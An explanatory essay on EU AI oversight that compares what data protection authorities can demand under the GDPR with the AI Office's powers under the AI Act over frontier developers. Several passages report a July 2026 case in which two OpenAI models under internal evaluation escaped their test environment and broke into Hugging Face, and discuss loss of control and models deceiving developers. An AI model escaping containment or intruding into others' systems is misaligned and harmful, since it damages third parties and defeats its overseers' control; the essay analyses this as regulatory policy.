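# Should Data Protection Authorities Oversee Frontier AI?

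## The question, the regulators and the frontier models

Data protection authorities (DPAs) are the public bodies that enforce privacy law in the European Union. Every member state has at least one. Since May 2018 they have enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any organisation that handles information about people. When the EU wrote a law for artificial intelligence, it needed somebody to enforce it. The DPAs were an obvious candidate because they already supervised many of the same companies and could fine them. Governments could also create a new agency or leave AI to the regulators of individual industries, such as banking, medicines or aviation.

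The choice is hardest for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that develop them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing text and computer code or answering questions, and other companies build products on it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. Only the strongest of these count as frontier models, and which ones qualify changes over time.

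### Frontier harms and privacy harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. People may misuse it for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks or the development of biological and chemical weapons. It may malfunction, either because it is unreliable or because humans lose control of it. It may also disrupt society more broadly, for instance in labour markets. Frontier oversight concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control because these could harm very many people at once.

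With biological weapons, the worry is mostly about expertise, because few people know how to design a dangerous pathogen and that scarcity protects everyone else. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent international expert consensus that frontier models, as they improve, are lowering the expertise needed for such misuse.

A case in July 2026 involved both a cyberattack and loss of control. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that this happened shortly before the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company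 blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

A privacy harm starts when somebody collects information about a particular person without a legal basis, leaks it, or uses it to make an unfair decision. The victim is usually identifiable, at least in principle, and can complain. A DPA looking at the Hugging Face break-in could ask whether anyone's personal data leaked. It would need to know what the models can do and how well the developer controls them to work out why two of them got out of their test environment and whether the next ones will. Those questions would be just as urgent if the servers had held no personal data. The same goes for a model that helps someone design a pathogen, where the eventual victims may never have had any contact with the model or its maker, and oversight would have failed by the time they could complain.

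Frontier risks and data protection risks can overlap, though. Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU's AI law, lists discrimination and harm to privacy as risks alongside weapons development, offensive hacking, self-replicating models and interference with critical infrastructure. A model that recited memorised medical details to millions of users would be both a frontier problem and a data protection problem.

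### What a data protection authority does

Articles 51 to 59 of the GDPR set out a DPA's job. *CHAPTER VI*, the copy published by Luxembourg's DPA, the CNPD, lists 22 tasks. A DPA must handle complaints free of charge and tell the person complaining, within a reasonable period, how the case is going. It must also conduct investigations, advise parliament and government on new laws, explain the rules to the public, and approve codes of conduct. When it finds a breach, it can order changes, ban the use of the data or impose a fine. A DPA may refuse requests only when they are manifestly unfounded or excessive, so requests from the public determine much of its work.

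All the tasks on the list concern personal data. A DPA must follow developments in technology, but only insofar as they affect the protection of personal data, and the catch-all task at the end covers "any other tasks related to the protection of personal data". The people who head a DPA need skills "in particular" in that field. Article 58 still lets member states give their DPAs further powers by national law, provided that these do not interfere with cooperation between the authorities.

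That cooperation matters because most large technology companies operate in every EU country. The DPA of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it, and the other DPAs may object. They settle their disputes in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes all the national authorities and also issues guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a separate body, is the DPA for the EU's own institutions.

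EU law requires DPAs to act with "complete independence", so no minister may instruct them. Their members serve terms of at least four years and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Each authority chooses its own staff and has a separate, public budget. DPAs have these protections because the state is one of the biggest users of personal data. Police forces, tax offices and public hospitals hold files on nearly everyone, and a minister who could call off an investigation would eventually have a motive to do so. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights therefore makes control by an independent authority part of the right to data protection.

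### AI systems, AI models and their supervisors

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and later amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act's structure depends on a distinction between AI systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines both. An AI system infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In everyday terms, it is the product somebody uses. A GPAI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products.

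The Act's rules for AI systems depend on how they are used. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in sensitive areas. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Enforcement falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, a term from product safety law for bodies that check goods once they are on sale. They can demand documents and data sets, order corrections and impose penalties, and anyone may complain to them. Governments differed widely on who should do this work. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists national contact points that include a cybersecurity agency, a consumer protection centre, several communications regulators and a DPA.

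According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 88 of the Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to supervise how GPAI model developers meet their duties across the EU. The Commission does this work through its AI Office. The Office is not a separate legal body, so the Act's references to it mean the Commission.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid model and contrasts it with the GDPR, which national authorities enforce and under which they must cooperate when a case crosses borders. So EU lawmakers chose not to copy the GDPR's structure for the most powerful models. They kept something closer to it for most other AI, which researchers cited by Marcelin warn could lead to uneven enforcement.

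The Commission supervises GPAI models and some AI systems, while countries supervise other systems. Since the 2026 amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the GPAI model inside them, such as a chatbot that a frontier company runs on its own model. The AI Office also has sole charge of AI within the very largest online platforms and search engines. National bodies still supervise some systems as exceptions to the same-provider rule, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

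The two levels also have different timetables. Developers of GPAI models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So comparing the two levels today means comparing a regulator already at work with national authorities whose main task under the Act hasn't begun.

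### GPAI models with systemic risk

The AI Act's closest category to "frontier AI" is the GPAI model with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under the formal definition in Article 3, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

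Since nobody can read capabilities straight off a model, the law uses a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless there is reason to think otherwise, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of text, it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need

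6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the line. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For comparison, the Commission's guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose at all from 10²³ operations, a hundredth of that amount.

The definition of high-impact capabilities moves up with the best models, but the threshold is a fixed number. As computing gets cheaper, more models that are nowhere near the frontier cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission is reviewing the figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. For a regulator this is partly a question of workload, because each additional model brings its developer under extra duties that somebody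 has to check.

Those duties are to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, which developers can use to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that the code always requires developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. Privacy is not on that list, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

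### Three ways to assign the work

The DPAs' own board, the EDPB, has argued for extending their role, at least for high-risk AI systems. Longinidou, in *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, quotes an EDPB statement calling them "indispensable actors" in the safe deployment of AI. She sees the appeal, since the GDPR and the AI Act both cover transparency, fairness and the assessment of risks to people's rights, but she warns that DPAs already have many tasks and limited resources.

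Spain instead created a specialist agency, AESIA, which works alongside a DPA whose role is largely unchanged. The Commission's AI Office is also a specialist body, but it is part of a political executive.

Relying on sector regulators means whoever already supervises an industry also supervises its AI. The AI Act does this in places. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, financial supervisors normally check the high-risk AI banks use in their financial services, and the authorities for regulated products check the AI inside those products. This approach suits a credit-scoring tool but not a frontier model, because a frontier model belongs to no particular industry.

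In practice most arrangements are mixtures. The Dutch DPA and other Dutch regulators proposed that the DPA take the lead on AI while sector supervisors kept their own fields. Article 74 is also a mixture. Where police, border or judicial authorities use high-risk AI, a member state must appoint either a DPA or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, and the EDPS supervises AI in the EU's own institutions. Lawmakers therefore required DPA-style independence where the state uses the technology, but not for frontier models, whose developers are mostly private companies.

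### What the supervisor would have to do

Whether DPAs should oversee AI is really several questions. Suppose a recruitment firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants and runs on another company's frontier model. DPAs already handle the questions about personal data in AI, such as whether the developer had a lawful basis for training the model on it and whether the recruitment firm handles applicants' files properly. Whether the tool ranks people accurately and without discrimination, under proper human supervision, is a question about a high-risk AI system and will fall to a market surveillance authority, which may or may not be a DPA. Whether the underlying model could also help someone break into a power company's network is a question of frontier safety, unrelated to recruitment or personal data, and in the EU it belongs to the AI Office. A DPA could be excellent at the first job, decent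 at the second and out of its depth on the third.

Five criteria help to judge whether a body is fit for any of these jobs. One is legal reach, meaning whether the regulator can demand information and order changes even where no personal data is at stake. Another is technical skill, because somebody has to test whether a model can write a working attack, or at least notice when a developer's own tests are poor. A third is speed, because developers replace their models so often that a ruling after several years may concern a product nobody uses any more. Speed also matters before release, since developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

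A regulator must be independent of governments as well as companies. The AI Office is at a disadvantage to any DPA on this test because it is part of the Commission, which also runs programmes to increase investment in AI and its use across Europe. The last test is resources, which are easy to promise. The GDPR obliges every government to give its DPA the staff and money it needs, without specifying an amount. According to the European Parliament, the 2026 amendments oblige the Commission to do likewise for the AI Office. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

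The usual argument against the DPAs is that they have enforced the GDPR slowly and weakly against large technology companies. Even where that is true, the remedy depends on the cause, which might be their mandate, the procedure for cross-border cases, or a shortage of money and staff. If the mandate is to blame, a parliament would have to rewrite the DPAs' legal powers before giving them oversight of frontier AI. A bad cross-border procedure is a reason not to copy the GDPR's structure, but hardly a reason to reject the people who work within it, who might do well under a different one. If the DPAs lack money, a new agency with the same budget would do no better.

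## What the law lets each regulator demand of a frontier developer

Article 58 of the GDPR lists what a data protection authority (DPA) may demand and order. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do the same for the Commission and its AI Office. Both laws back these powers with large fines. But a DPA's powers apply to the processing of personal data, while the AI Office's apply to the model itself.

### Powers over personal data

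Under Article 58, a DPA can order a company to supply any information the authority needs for its tasks. It can audit the company, access all the personal data the company holds, and, subject to national procedural rules, enter its premises to inspect the computers. If the DPA finds a problem, it can order the company to change how it handles data, erase the data, stop sending it abroad, or stop processing it temporarily or permanently.

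"Processing" covers nearly anything a company can do with data, including collecting, storing and deleting it. Frontier developers do a great deal of processing. Text scraped from the web is full of names and details of people's lives, and users type their medical worries into chatbots. A ban on processing could badly hurt a developer, since its chatbot couldn't answer users without processing their messages.

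Even inside a company, though, a DPA has a right only to the information it needs for its tasks. Suppose a developer trained a model only on protein sequences and chemistry papers, after removing the authors' names. A DPA could check whether the names were really gone, but investigating whether the model could help somebody make a toxin would be outside its remit.

Articles 32 to 36 of the GDPR, summarised in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), put duties on the company itself. It must protect personal data with suitable technical and organisational measures, and it has 72 hours to report a breach when the law requires notice. Before processing data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, it must assess the impact. If the risk is still high after precautions, it must consult the DPA before processing begins. This consultation is the nearest thing in the GDPR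 to a review before release.

An ambitious DPA might try to base frontier oversight on the GDPR's impact assessment. The assessment concerns risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which extend beyond privacy and include some that a person killed in a biological attack would lose. But it covers only risks that arise from processing personal data, and a model doesn't learn to design pathogens from the names in its training text. Removing every name wouldn't reduce the danger. The argument works better for manipulation, because a chatbot might use a user's personal data to change that user's mind, and the processing would then be part of the harm.

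Article 83 of the GDPR sets two tiers of fines. A company that breaks the regulation's basic principles or defies a DPA's order can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for failures in security, breach notification or impact assessment, which are the duties that come closest to safety work.

### Powers over models

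Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) says the DPAs' joint board, the European Data Protection Board, has no part in enforcing the Act because its job is to ensure the GDPR is applied consistently. The Supervisor adds that DPAs still regulate many AI systems because those systems process personal data.

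According to the text of the law in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, a market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers where the authority's own work requires it. A DPA that its government has also appointed as a market surveillance authority could therefore prompt an investigation of a frontier model, but could not run one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that build products on a model may also complain about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a formal alert by simple majority. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

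*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as an escalating sequence that begins with requests for information. Under *Article 91* (European Commission), the Commission may request the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must give its reasons and a deadline. A developer that sends misleading answers risks a fine.

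A safety regulator most needs the power to examine models directly. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can evaluate a model only if the developer's information was insufficient to judge compliance or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The power to compel access matters because the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July 2026.

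A DPA can inspect computers too, but it would be looking for personal data. It couldn't test how many hacking problems a model can solve. It does have one investigative advantage, the right to enter a developer's premises, which Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't grant.

As a last step, the European Commission may request under Article 93 that a developer take measures to comply, reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

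This article's power to request steps towards compliance covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but oddly not the duties in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. So if a developer's risk assessment is weak, the Commission can't use that power to request a better one. It can fine the developer, or evaluate the model and request that the developer reduce the risk if the results raise a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model without evaluating it first, but that would be a drastic response to a weak risk assessment.

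The developer can offer commitments during talks with the Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle without a finding that they broke the rules.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The four grounds listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu are breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a requested measure.

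For the duties that matter to frontier safety, the AI Act allows larger fines than the GDPR, although commentators, including Christoph, tend to compare the AI Act's 3% of turnover with the GDPR's 4%. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act for poor security around a model with systemic risk, but only up to €400 million under the GDPR for poor data security. The GDPR's 4% maximum would apply if the developer defied a DPA's order, for which it could be fined up to €800 million.

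Regulators cannot yet demand full compliance for every model. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Five oversight tasks

The table applies both laws to five things that a frontier supervisor would want to do.

| Task | DPA, under the GDPR | AI Office, under the AI Act |
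|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can review the developer's impact assessment, but only for the processing of personal data | Can demand the developer's test results and evaluate the model itself |
| Security of model weights | Only where the weights, or the systems around them, hold personal data | Yes. Article 55 requires developers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
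| Incident reports | Breaches of personal data, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" |
| Models used only inside the company | Yes, wherever the company uses them to process personal data | Disputed |
| Withdrawal | Can ban processing or order erasure, which may take a service offline | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A DPA's powers over weights depend on whether they contain personal data. Models sometimes memorise passages of their training text, so weights can contain personal data, and in principle an order to erase that data could apply to the model itself. But if the weights contain no personal data, stealing them is not a personal data breach, however dangerous the model is.

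Withdrawal has a practical limit under either law. When a developer has published its weights for download, neither regulator can get the copies back.

A DPA has clearer legal authority over internal models, because the GDPR applies to the processing of personal data whether or not the company ever sells the result. The AI Act mostly regulates products on the market. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act applies to models that a company keeps for itself. This matters because developers usually have their best models in-house before anyone else does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Developers also use models to build the next generation of models, and many researchers worry about losing control during that process.

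The argument that the EU AI Act covers unreleased models starts with the phrase "putting into service". The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". That would seem to cover a developer whose European staff use an unreleased assistant. But the phrase applies to AI systems. For GPAI models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Both sides can cite Recital 97, in the preamble. It makes an exception for models a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

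Two exemptions narrow the scope of the EU AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo reconciles these provisions by looking at what the company does with the model. The Act applies if the company puts an internal model to ordinary use, such as in its legal or personnel department. It doesn't apply to a model built and used only for scientific research, and testing before internal use begins is arguably exempt too. That reading is coherent, but it depends heavily on how "solely" is interpreted, since an AI company could describe much of its daily work as research. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids this difficulty by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from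 internal use.

Pistillo distinguishes this from the simpler case of a developer that plans to release a model with systemic risk. That developer's duties begin well before the release. Developers that sign the Code of Practice promise to assess risks across the model's entire life cycle, and to continue developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable.

### The July 2026 incident under both laws

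The July break-in at Hugging Face, by two OpenAI models that were undergoing an internal evaluation, would raise different questions for each regulator.

A DPA would begin with Hugging Face, the victim, and direct most of its scrutiny there. Its role would depend on what the models reached. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face first disclosed access to a limited set of internal datasets and to service credentials. It later found no bulk extraction from its databases on the machines it examined. Service credentials often belong to software rather than to people, so they may not be personal data. If the datasets held names or email addresses, Hugging Face had to notify a DPA unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The DPA could then demand records, order the company to warn the people affected, and ask whether its security had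 been good enough.

If OpenAI's models had taken personal data, a DPA could ask what they copied, argue that OpenAI now held the data without a legal basis, and order OpenAI to delete it. OpenAI might answer that it had never decided to collect anything. The GDPR puts the main duties on whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, and a developer whose program acted against its intentions fits that definition badly. Even if the DPA won the argument, it would get some files deleted but would have no power to make OpenAI show that its next test environment was safer.

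The AI Office could ask about the models and the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that the public account left unanswered: how hard the environment was to escape, how OpenAI noticed, how long that took, whether earlier episodes had given any warning, and what safeguards would be in place when testing resumed. The article is mainly about American law, but its questions would fit easily into an Article 91 request, because the answers bear on whether OpenAI had assessed and reduced the risks. The Office could then evaluate the models, after which the Commission could request better safeguards.

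In July, however, the Office could not yet compel any of this. OpenAI's duties already applied, but the Commission's enforcement powers had not begun. The Commission can now investigate, but it is debatable whether it can fine a company for a failure that happened before it had the power to fine.

The dispute over internal models is also relevant here. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incident raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI questions in October and was still assessing the replies in early December. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incident could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research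 exemption, though legal experts had doubted in October that the Act reaches that far.

The answer might even differ between the two models, which Arnold and Llerena identify as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The Commission can cite duties that apply throughout the life of a model already on the EU market, while OpenAI has a stronger argument that it was only testing the unreleased one. The wording allows the law to cover only one model's part in the break-in, though that would be a strange result.

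The EU AI Act also imposes a duty to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). When the Commission published its reporting form, it stressed that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

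All of these are harms that have already happened. A model's escape that caused no damage might not qualify, although a safety regulator would learn almost as much from it. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch notes that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. Benifei's complaint about learning of it from a blog post is consistent with this, since a report to the Office doesn't automatically reach members of the European Parliament.

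By contrast, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

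American state laws are no stricter. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way, with four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but it has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the July incident met all of them.

One advantage of the GDPR's wording is that a company must report a personal data breach that is likely to put people at risk, even if no one has been harmed yet. Lawmakers could write the same test for dangerous models, whichever regulator receives the reports.

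### When both regulators have a case

*The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime* (Mazur, July 2026) examines how far the AI Act involves DPAs in enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI). It concludes that the Act should not reduce the powers DPAs have under data protection law. But no provision directly ensures that a DPA and the AI Office tell each other when they start proceedings over a GPAI model or a system built on one. If personal data had left Hugging Face, both could have opened cases on the same event without either knowing about the other's.

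Mazur proposes requiring them to notify each other in such cases. This would help most where a government has not made its DPA a market surveillance authority, because that DPA lacks the formal route to the Commission under Article 88. It could also prevent contradictory decisions, such as the AI Office asking a developer to keep detailed conversation logs for safety monitoring while a DPA orders it to delete them.

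Without such a rule, the two have to rely on "sincere cooperation", a general principle of EU law that obliges EU institutions and member states to help each other. For example, in a 2023 judgment involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to consider data protection questions that came up in its own case, provided it cooperated closely with the DPAs. *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence* (de Hert and Hajduk, 2024) calls the ruling a step forward but describes the EU's rules on cooperation between different kinds of regulator as scattered, and the GDPR itself has no such rules.

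They also defend overlap, arguing that two regulators with different tools can support each other and that a company that satisfies one may still have to answer to the other. This is a fair objection to a single hierarchy, but overlap only works if the regulators know about each other's cases, which strengthens the argument for Mazur's notification rule. The rule is a modest reform that would not require moving any powers, but it would not settle which regulator goes first or whose order prevails. Mazur's article concerns the data protection problems of general-purpose AI, so it does not argue for giving DPAs a say over biological weapons.

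AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder for regulators to coordinate. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents make the division of responsibility between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities less clear and could delay intervention. For example, a small company might build an AI travel agent on a frontier model, and the agent might start misusing customers' passport details. The AI Office would oversee the model, a national authority the product, and a DPA the handling of the passport details, but at first nobody may know where the fault lies.

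### Proposed changes to the GDPR

A narrower definition of personal data would reduce all of a DPA's powers. The Commission proposed one in November 2025 in a two-part package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the GDPR's definition. According to Wilson Sonsini, it also did not affect when the Commission's powers over GPAI models begin.

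The other part contains the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR. Information would be personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person. The GDPR might then not cover a developer's use of coded medical records if it lacked the key, even if the law still covered the hospital that coded them. The draft would also confirm that developers may rely on their "legitimate interests" to train and run AI on personal data, unless people's own interests outweigh them. Companies would have to report only high-risk breaches to the DPA, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

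The European Parliament and the national governments can amend a Commission proposal, and it has no legal force until they adopt it. As drafted, these changes would reduce what DPAs can demand from developers on data protection, and none would let a DPA test a model for dangerous capabilities.

### Powers that a new law could add

EU member states may give their DPAs extra powers, but not the supervision of GPAI models, which belongs to the Commission alone. EU lawmakers could change that by amending the Act, and a country outside the EU could give its DPA whatever mandate it liked. A statute that let a DPA evaluate models and halt releases would fill most of the gaps in the table above, but current law doesn't show whether the DPA would do that work well.

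The text of the law also doesn't show how often a regulator uses its powers. The European Commission says the AI Office's first choice is "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. It says the office may use formal powers when these talks are not enough, so a developer could spend years in talks without receiving an order.

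## Arguments for and against giving an existing agency a new task

On 16 July 2024, four days after the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal, the DPAs used Statement 3/2024 of their joint board, the EDPB, to ask for a large part in enforcing the Act. The Act lets governments choose their own market surveillance authorities, so the DPAs were in effect asking governments to choose them.

### The authorities' case

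The CNIL (2024), France's DPA, lists the board's requests in *Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems*. The DPAs wanted to supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes, as well as other high-risk systems that may affect people's rights, particularly by using personal data. They also asked to be the single point of contact, the office that the public and other countries' regulators approach first.

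The DPAs mainly argued that they already had experience dealing with AI's effects on fundamental rights. The CNIL added that it had an expert department for AI. The board's deputy chair also cited the DPAs' "complete independence", according to heise's *EU data protectionists want to take control of the AI regulation*. The board argued that companies would have more legal certainty and be less likely to receive contradictory orders if one body enforced both the AI Act and the GDPR.

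heise's *Germany's data protection authorities also want to enforce the AI Act* describes a similar bid by Germany's federal and state DPAs in May 2024. They pointed out that they already supervised any AI system that processes personal data, so a second authority would duplicate their work. They argued that companies would get "advice and supervision from a single source". Their bid excluded some fields, such as motor vehicles, finance and critical infrastructure. Germany later decided not to give them the role.

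Part of the German case was that the AI Act already pointed to DPAs for policing, borders and the courts, so it would be simplest to give them the rest. That doesn't follow, because in those fields the state itself uses the technology. That reason for putting a DPA in charge doesn't apply to an exam-marking tool sold by a private company.

None of these documents called for DPAs to oversee frontier models. The EDPB's statement concerned high-risk systems and treated the Commission's AI Office as a partner. The case for having DPAs oversee frontier developers therefore has to go further than these documents do. The argument from independence applies well to frontier AI, because a regulator that ministers can't instruct is useful for any technology that governments badly want. The argument from DPAs' experience with people's rights applies less well, and their existing powers cover only personal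 data.

### Savings and start-up costs

Economists speak of economies of scope when one organisation can do two jobs more cheaply than two organisations could. If C stands for cost, the condition is

C(privacy and AI together) < C(privacy alone) + C(AI alone).

The condition probably holds for a high-risk system such as a recruitment tool. An inspector checking how the company handles applicants' files will read many of the documents needed to check whether the tool discriminates, and one visit could serve both purposes. The two jobs overlap less for a frontier model. They could share a building, a payroll, some lawyers and a contact at the company, but the skills needed to test whether a model can write a cyberattack are little help in handling a complaint about a neighbour's camera. The argument is therefore strongest for the work the DPAs requested.

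The time it takes to set up a new agency also favours using an existing one. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compare three national options in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*. The first, a new agency, could hire people specifically for AI, but it would usually take a long time to set up and might lack knowledge of individual industries. The second, an existing agency, has an organisation in place but may see AI too narrowly. The third is a "competence center", a team of lawyers and computer scientists inside an existing authority. For Germany, they preferred the second and third options to the first, and suggested placing such a centre in the banking or network regulator.

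Even a small agency needs a director, an accounts department and secure computers. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the Commission once estimated that enforcing the AI Act would take between 1 and 25 extra staff per member state. A separate agency would make no sense at the low end of that range.

*The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński 2026) reports that Poland's government wanted to pool scarce AI specialists in a new commission instead of having every regulator compete for them. Early drafts of the law gave the commission its own bureau, but the finance ministry objected to the cost, and the February 2026 draft put the supporting staff inside the digital ministry. Under that draft, the commission would depend on the ministry for its staff and budget while being expected to oversee the ministry's policies independently. An established DPA already has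 the separate budget and staff that Poland's commission lost, although it would have to stretch them to cover AI as well.

### Work that is hard to measure

The best-known theoretical objection to combining jobs comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no standard test measures.

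In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The employer pays α₁ per unit of measured output on the first and α₂ on the second. If the worker's personal cost C depends only on total effort, the worker maximises

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An extra hour is equally burdensome to the worker on either task, so if the bonus rate for the first task (α₁) is even slightly higher than the rate for the second (α₂), the worker spends every hour on the first. The employer could raise α₂, but if the second task is hard to measure, the worker's pay then depends heavily on luck, and a cautious worker will want compensation for that. If nobody can measure the second task at all, the employer can't pay a bonus for it, and the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus for either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who can split the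 work should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

Regulators are not paid by the case, but parliaments can call their heads to hearings, cut their budgets or shrink their remits. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses such pressures to apply the theory to American government agencies. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. The main example is the US Forest Service, which had to produce timber and protect wildlife. Timber is easy to count, while rare animals are often hard even to find, and for decades critics accused the service of favouring timber.

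A DPA can report how many complaints it closed and how much it collected in fines, but not how many biological attacks better testing stopped a model from assisting. If politicians judge the agency by its numbers, its managers will be tempted to move staff towards complaints. Biber's prediction holds even when officials are honest and hardworking and the agency wants exactly what parliament wants.

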